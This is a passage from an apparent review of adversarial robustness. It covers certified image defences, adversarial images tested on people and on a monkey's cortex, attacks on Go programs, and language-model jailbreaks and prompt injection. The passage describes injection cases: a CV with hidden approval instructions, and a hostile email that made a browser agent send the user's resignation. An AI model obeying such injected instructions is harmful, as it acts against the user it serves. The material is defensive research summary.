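Smoothing certifies almost three times as many ImageNet images as *LipNeXt* at a radius of 1.0, partly because it can use large pretrained models. But Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 64% could be off by about nine points either way, and their five-point lead over the earlier method is a difference of five images. Their CIFAR-10 results come from 500 images and a fairly small classifier. SmoothAdv, a method from 2019, did slightly better on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, with 63.4%.

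The two methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. *LipNeXt* produces a prediction and its certificate in one pass. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,100 noisy copies of each image and ran every copy through a diffusion model (with 552 million parameters on ImageNet) and then the classifier. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and no diffusion model, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

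Both papers certify only ℓ2 changes, and their guarantees are weak when converted to ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ guarantee of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the results in the table reach only 4.6/255, on 46.6% of images. On a 224 × 224 image, 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1. Hedayatnia and colleagues can't reach that even with their largest noise, σ = 1, because a unanimous vote of 10,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only about 3.2. Methods that certify ℓ∞ directly would avoid the loss from conversion.

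### What certificates achieve and leave out

Certificates eliminate adversarial examples in the strictest sense for the images they cover. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, they cover about 63% of CIFAR-10 images and 74% of the small ImageNet sample. At the same budget, attacks on the best adversarially trained network fail on 85.0% of CIFAR-10 images. The certified classifiers are different networks, designed to be easier to prove robust as well as harder to attack, so the difference between the two CIFAR-10 figures doesn't show how many of the adversarially trained network's correct answers a better attack could overturn.

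On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy is only five points below its clean accuracy, so it nearly meets the standard that the two be equal. But the guarantee covers only changes that are tiny for an image of that size, equivalent to changing every value by about a third of one level out of 255. The best ordinary model is also 12 points more accurate on clean images than the smoothed classifier.

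A certificate gives no protection against changes outside its radius, even harmless-looking ones. Turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1.73, and doing the same to a patch of 3 × 3 pixels is a change of length 5.2. If neighbouring colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph typically differ by 0.05, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel is a change of about 2.8. A small rotation can change the picture just as much. Proofs for such changes need their own definition of distance. For text, Brau and colleagues describe certificates that count how many edits a classifier withstands.

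The proofs also don't establish whether a change alters what a picture shows. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right that some changes within 8/255 alter what people see, a classifier certified at that budget on every CIFAR-10 image would label some of the altered pictures differently than people do.

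## Are people free of adversarial examples?

Researchers usually cite human vision as proof that a robust classifier can exist. Pal and colleagues used it to argue that natural images must be localized, and Fawzi and colleagues noted that it would mean a smooth generator with a large latent dimension d cannot describe photographs. Both arguments require people to withstand the worst change within the perturbation budget, but everyday experience shows only that they cope with noise and with attacks designed for machines.

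Projected gradient descent requires the slope of the output with respect to every colour value, which nobody can calculate for a brain. Researchers therefore alter images to fool neural networks, then test whether the same images also fool people.

### Brief glimpses of heavily altered images

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues attacked ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They also added a layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. They limited the ℓ∞ change to 32/255, which is eight times the usual ImageNet limit and large enough to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a rapid series of random patterns, and chose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog".

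Any visible disturbance might cause mistakes, so the researchers also showed people images in which the perturbation, but not the photograph, was turned upside down. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, and 29 were less accurate with it than on unaltered photographs.

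In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered to make networks call it a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". At a perturbation budget of 40/255, people chose the class the perturbation targeted more than half the time in all three groups of classes. The perturbations therefore pushed people towards a particular class as well as making the image harder to recognise.

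The effect was modest. In an experiment of the same design, the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*). Elsayed and colleagues judged that people with unlimited time generally still see the original class. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit for images of cats and dogs, people misclassified 13.5% of attacked images and 8.9% of controls. The researchers accept that changes this large may simply have hidden parts of the animal.

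### Small changes with no time limit

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and let people look for as long as they liked. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments, choosing which of two altered versions of the same photograph looked more like a given class. For example, one copy of an omelette photograph might carry a change that makes networks call it a cat, and the other a change that makes them call it a truck. Neither copy looks like a cat, so people asked which looks more like one can't rely on the picture's obvious content.

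On average, people picked the version that the networks favoured 53% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a perturbation of 2/255, they did so 52% of the time in the experiment with two competing classes. A network that the researchers had not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. Assuming that an unaffected observer guesses, the perturbation influenced people on about 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

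The attacks biased people's forced choices, but the effect was too weak to change their ordinary answers. When people classified single images, they made few errors, even with perturbations of 16/255.

The results of such experiments depend on their design. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, concluded that people can anticipate how machines will label adversarial images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found only weak agreement between people and networks, and it fell to near chance when they controlled the choice of images and answers. They attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues partly address this problem. People's choices in their experiments changed with the class named in the question, so people were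 not just picking the more distorted picture, though they could still have been responding to a hint of colour or texture.

### Attacks designed on robust networks

Perturbations generated from a robust network affect people much more than those from an ordinary one. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. They showed the resulting images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked which of nine kinds of animal each image contained.

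At an ℓ2 budget of 30, images altered to fool a robust network stopped people from reporting the original class about 90% of the time. Alterations of the same size designed to fool the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the researchers targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The disruption was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the short exposure doesn't explain it.

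A change of length 30 is large by the standards of robustness research. On a 224 × 224 colour image, it equals moving every colour value by about 20/255, and it is ten times the limit the researchers used to train their most effective network. But people still recognise images under random noise of this length, and two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Disrupting people at the same rate as a separately trained robust network took about twice as much change.

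These attacks probably work on people because a robust network doesn't rely on many of the faint patterns that fool ordinary networks. To change its output, the attacker has to alter features that people also use, so the picture begins to look like something else to them too.

It is therefore unclear whether the attacks fooled people or changed the correct answer. The corrupted-instance definition counts any answer other than the original class as an error. The error-region definition requires a correct label for the altered picture, which people normally supply. Elsayed and colleagues could use unhurried viewers' answers to judge those of hurried viewers. They acknowledge that an experiment on people with unlimited time would need a better source of correct answers than human labels.

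### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, came closer to attacking a biological visual system directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that supports object recognition. They repeated the following procedure over six days:

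1. Use a network as a model of the 21 sites, and attack it to find image changes that should greatly alter each site's response.
2. Show the monkey the original and altered images for 100 milliseconds each and record the responses.
3. Retrain the model on those responses, so that the next day's attacks fit the neurons better.

The ℓ2 budgets ranged from 1 to 10, and the smallest allows less change than turning a single black pixel white. At that budget, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last.

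To compare neurons with network units, the researchers divided each change in response by the usual spread of responses to unaltered images. The neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The comparison probably understates the neurons' sensitivity, because the researchers attacked them through an imperfect model but had full access to the networks.

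On average, a change of length 4 made a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred class as to one from its most preferred class. At length 10, firing reached about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred class.

These results are about responses at individual sites, not what the monkey recognised. Recognition depends on many neurons, and a change designed for one site won't necessarily push the others towards the same wrong answer.

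| Work | Tested on | Budget | Viewing time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 people | ℓ∞, 32/255 or 40/255 | 63–71 ms | Fooled people slightly more often than controls |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, main experiments | nearly 400 people in each | ℓ∞, 2/255 to 16/255 | No limit | Biased people without fooling them |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 people | ℓ2, up to 30 | 200 ms | Changed about 90% of reports at the full budget |
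| Guo and colleagues | 21 sites in a monkey's brain | ℓ2, 1 to 10 | 100 ms | Changed neural responses; no test of recognition |

### The images that beat the best CIFAR-10 network

Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by up to 8/255, a standard benchmark limit. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network got wrong. The people worked in their own time, marked their confidence as low or high, and then classified the original images.

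The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of these four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. Of the invalid images, 39% misled the network and most of the people in the same way. In these, the attack had added features that the original lacked, such as those of a bird, deer or dog. The other invalid images no longer showed any object clearly.

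The estimate of 90.46% for human accuracy covers 10,000 images, but the raters saw only 2,629 of them. On average, they gave the original label for about 1,675 of those, or 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get the other 7,371 right because the network had, which brings the total to 9,046. If people would miss 2% of the images they weren't shown, the estimate would fall to 89.0%.

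The attack did not cause all of the raters' mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Accuracy on the originals was therefore 85% if they mean per cent, or 89% if they mean percentage points. About 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points of human error would have occurred without any attack, and some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise to begin with. Three raters, from the team that trained the network, are also too few to establish the exact rate of human error.

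A larger problem is that AutoAttack optimised these images against the network, not against people. The same calculation gives GPT-4 an accuracy of 85.31%, far above the network's 73.71%, although GPT-4 recognised only 44% of the 2,629 images. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean GPT-4 is more robust than their network, because the attack never targeted GPT-4. They give the same warning about the human figure, which estimates how often the original class remains visible, so human robust accuracy could be much lower.

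### Why 100% may be the wrong target

Since some changes within the budget alter what a picture shows, a network could score 100% only by ignoring changes that people can see. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore propose dropping the images an attack can make invalid, which raises their estimate of human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. But experiments by Gaziv and colleagues suggest that the changes people see depend on the network under attack. A list of invalid images made with one network may not suit another, and checking each new network would require more human raters.

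Invalid images can also enter adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an example in which a ten-step training attack turned a picture of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, while the label stayed "horse". Such images could contribute to the plateau that their scaling law predicts, but the researchers didn't measure how common these images are.

Nobody has made a comparable count for ImageNet at 4/255, which limits a perturbation's ℓ2 length to 6.1. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, the best attack needed perturbations of length about 9 to make people choose its target class more than 10% of the time. Complete changes of class may therefore be rarer at the usual ImageNet budget, although a better attack could find more of them.

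### The attack that nobody can run

Every experiment on people so far has used attacks designed for something other than people. A recent experiment on networks suggests how much vulnerability such attacks can miss. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet networks classified differently. For example, the first network classified one picture as a lion and the second classified it as a race car. Sixty people chose between the two classes with no time limit.

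On pictures that targeted it, each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because a person choosing between two networks' opposite answers always agrees with exactly one of them. One network could still have done clearly better than the others, but none did. On pictures that targeted the other networks, each agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Many of a network's disagreements with people therefore appear only when someone targets that network.

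Seventeen other robust networks, which had no part in making the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks' agreement with people did not increase with their robustness. This doesn't contradict their robustness scores, because the pictures were not made by slightly changing photographs. But it shows that a network can resist small changes and still make errors that people don't.

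Reznik and colleagues say their experiment can't rule out that an individual person has errors that appear only under a targeted attack. Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why people with unlimited time resisted their attacks. The brain's feedback connections might make people more robust, or people might be just as vulnerable to attacks that nobody knows how to compute from ordinary networks.

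The improvement over six days in Guo and colleagues' experiment suggests that better models of the brain could narrow this uncertainty. But according to *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), which studies models of human visual areas, the effect of targeted noise on brain responses measured by scans is still unknown. Gaziv and colleagues call their results lower bounds on human sensitivity, since a more accurate model might reveal smaller image changes that work. Human vision shows that a classifier can resist the attacks that fool ordinary networks, but nobody knows whether human vision resists every change within the same size limit.

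## Do larger and more capable systems become robust?

The image classifiers in earlier sections do one narrow job, and most are small by current standards. A more capable system might avoid their mistakes just by being better at its task. The board game Go is a good test of this idea because Go programs have played far better than any person for years.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

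In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. The adversary could make only legal moves. During training, it could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the weights. This setting has no perturbation budget, and an error is a blunder that loses KataGo the game.

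Their first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary led on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. This adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The original KataGo, without the change to passing, lost 72% of games even when it searched ten million positions per move.

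Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they found particular weaknesses in KataGo without learning to play well. Human experts could copy the ring strategy to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

These weaknesses are not inherent to Go. The game is finite and both players can see the whole board, so a strategy that no opponent can exploit must exist, although nobody can compute it. KataGo learns by self-play, which means training on games against itself. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable strategy. The practical version made KataGo superhuman on average but still exploitable.

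### Three attempts to fix the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They expected Go to favour the defender because an attacker has few legal moves and there is no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and worst-case play.

- *Training on known positions.* KataGo's developer had begun to start a small share of its self-play games, at most a few tenths of a per cent, from positions that exhibit the ring attack.
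- *Repeated rounds.* The researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds.
- *A new architecture.* They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case convolution had caused the weakness.

Training on known positions produced a program that never lost to the original adversary, and the program from the nine rounds beat nearly every attack it had trained against. New adversaries still found ways to win:

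| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | Not ring-shaped | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
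| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack that won 91% of games used 6% as much compute as the program it beat, and the one that won 81% used less than 5%. The defences still made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary almost always lost once the defended program searched 4,096 positions, whereas the original KataGo usually lost to its adversary with the same amount of search.

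Most of the new attacks varied the size and surroundings of the ring. People see these variations as minor and find them no harder to defend against, but the programs had to learn them almost one by one. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program playing against itself may never explore the positions that both sides misplay.

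They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and suggest that training on enough attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Finding the attacks is the bottleneck. In the nine-round experiment, it took 18 times as much compute as the defence.

### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can raise a pixel by 1/255, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so gradients are a poorer guide to which change will work in text than in images. Researchers also have no agreed norm for measuring the size of a change to text, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it. They therefore usually let the attacker write anything.

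Success is also harder to define. An image attack succeeds if the label is wrong, but someone has to judge whether a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to break its developer's rules, has produced a harmful or forbidden response.

Rando and colleagues argue that these differences make the problem harder to solve and to evaluate. In early 2025, they judged that automated searches missed attacks that skilled people found, because the searches had no formal loss to maximise. Automated attackers have improved since. Without a limit on how attackers can change the input, defenders can't train against all the possible changes or prove anything that holds for all of them.

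Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a response is harmful. A defence could run the same judge internally and block every response it flags as harmful, which would guarantee a perfect score even where the judge is wrong. A model that refuses every request would also look perfectly safe. Because companies update their models without notice, other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

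Rando and colleagues acknowledge a more optimistic view. An image classifier has to use every label in the right circumstances, while a safeguard only has to prevent certain behaviour in all circumstances. It can refuse in uncertain cases, although this means turning away some harmless requests.

### Model size and adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) avoided most of the disputed judgements by turning language models into classifiers for questions with clear answers, such as whether an email is spam. The models came from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The attacker could add a short string of text to each input.

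Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Among chat models asked to refuse harmful requests, robustness rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, because larger models seem to learn more from each example.

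*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a later study that measures robustness by the compute an attack requires, compared Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It likewise found uneven benefits, with the gain from size depending on the type of attack.

Adversarial training helped much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image results. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each example took more compute to process.

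The protection still depended on the attack used in training. When the hostile text was moved from the end of the input to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small models lost more of theirs. No model reliably resisted the attack when the text was at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. At every model size, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker needed less than twice as much to maintain that rate. If each doubling forced the attacker to use 1.5 times as much, then after ten doublings the defender would be using about 1,000 times its original compute and the attacker only 58 times.

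Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender. If the shift continued, attacking very large models would eventually take more compute than defending them. This prediction extrapolates from classifiers and existing attack algorithms, and a more efficient attack would shift the balance back towards the attacker.

### More time to reason

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before answering, and they can use more or less compute to do so. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more reasoning time without any adversarial training for the tasks. In one group of tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained hostile instructions.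 As reasoning time increased, the attacker's success rate fell to or near zero in most settings.

The extra reasoning also improves ordinary performance, so the robustness doesn't come at the expense of accuracy. It does cost compute on each query.

More reasoning had a less dramatic effect when forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

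Extra reasoning gave little or no protection when an automated attacker could reword requests for harmful information, and the attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the scoring than to the model. Much of the information has innocent uses, so answering a reworded request that no longer expresses a harmful purpose may not break the rules. A similar problem arises when an attack changes a photograph so much that it no longer looks like its original class, because the correct response may have changed along with the input.

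The benefit had other limits. In some tests, a little more reasoning raised the attacker's success rate at first, apparently because the model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. Attacks that discouraged reasoning worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. An attacker who could directly set the numbers that represent text inside the model could succeed nearly every time, though public interfaces don't allow that access.

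Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason longer, provided the attacker can't see the reasoning. When the intermediate steps were accessible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. They add that hiding the steps isn't always enough, since some attacks extract hidden reasoning and some models use outside tools while reasoning.

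*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training creates that resemblance, so models that are already robust gain the most. Fragile models also gained when the researchers reduced the attack budget. On this account, extra reasoning can supplement adversarial training but can't replace it.

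### Safeguards around deployed models

Companies also place separate classifiers around a model to block forbidden requests and answers. Anthropic described such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). To test the newer system, people with access to the protected model looked for a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. A language model graded the answers against key points from an unprotected model's replies. This method catches evasive or empty answers that a count of refusals would miss, but the result depends on the grader.

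Classifiers of this kind block some harmless requests and use compute on every conversation, although the great majority involve no attack. A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate users, so a safeguard's resistance to jailbreaks can be judged only alongside its refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

Independent tests show that breaking the best safeguards now takes much more work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two models released six months apart. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break their safeguards against certain kinds of malicious request. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. But AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

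This improvement comes from targeted work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on such testing, the speaker attributes it to companies' investment in blocking a subset of dangerous requests, and says that other requests take the team only about ten minutes to unlock. The time also ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours across different providers' latest models. If robustness came with general capability, one model would not be so much weaker on some topics than on others.

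In July 2026, FAR.AI, the research institute behind the Go experiments of Tseng and colleagues, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the testers tried, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

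Other tests of OpenAI's models show why withstanding one set of attacks is weak evidence of safety. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. Penligent, a security vendor, reports from OpenAI's documentation that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

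These figures measure how much time or money an attack takes, and increasing them does not eliminate the vulnerability. A few hours of expert time or $14,000 would deter a casual user, but not a well-funded group. Attackers can also share a universal jailbreak, so the work of finding one may enable many harmful requests before the company blocks it. A company that hosts its own model can at least respond this way, but it can't update the safeguards on a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

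### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model, whereas in a *prompt injection*, someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user. For example, a job applicant might hide text in a CV instructing a recruiter's model to approve the application.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Training it to favour the real instructions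 makes an attack less likely to work, but doesn't create a boundary between the two.

OpenAI reached a similar view two weeks later about the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read pages and act for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in the agent. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a hostile email led the agent to send the user's resignation instead. The attacker also found strategies that human testers had missed. OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks, but called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to make exploitation continually harder. According to Techzine, Anthropic and Google also emphasise layered defences and continuous testing.

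Neither statement is a proof. The NCSC argument is about how current models process text, and a different architecture might separate instructions from data. OpenAI's admission carries some weight because it counts against the company's own product. It is also a reason for caution about the near-zero attack success rates in the web page tests of Zaremba and colleagues, where the attacker only wanted the model to output a particular word and did not adapt the attack to the model.

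David C recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software. When a model reads material from an outside party, the system should reduce the model's privileges to those of that party. An agent that can't send email while it reads a stranger's message can't forward the user's tax documents, even if the message fools it completely. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it makes the agent less useful and leaves the model just as easy to mislead.

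### Which image results carry over

The theorems about images mostly don't apply to unrestricted text. Concentration of measure, Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing all concern changes within a stated distance, and an attacker who can write a new message from scratch has no such limit. The predicted plateau near 90% on CIFAR-10 also can't be used to forecast results for language models, because it depends on the budget, the images and the training method.

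In experiments, Go programs, text classifiers and image classifiers all resist the attacks they trained on better than unfamiliar ones. In each case, a test that doesn't adapt to the defence overstates robustness.

Many language models also accept images, so attackers can try to fool them by altering pixels, as they did with earlier image classifiers. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on images altered by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard. Its accuracy on these images rose with reasoning time, but so did its accuracy on unaltered images, and nobody had optimised the attack against o1. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* also reports that extra compute helped against white-box attacks on images, mainly in models that were already robust.

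For image classifiers, scale has improved robustness most when researchers applied it to adversarial training. CLIP was trained on a very large collection of images and text, yet its perceptual manifolds still filled most of the available dimensions. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* instead enlarged both the network and the adversarial training set. According to Zaremba and colleagues, its best ImageNet model has about a billion parameters, was trained on about five billion examples, and reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 71%, more than ten points above previous work, but it still misclassified more than a quarter of the attacked images.
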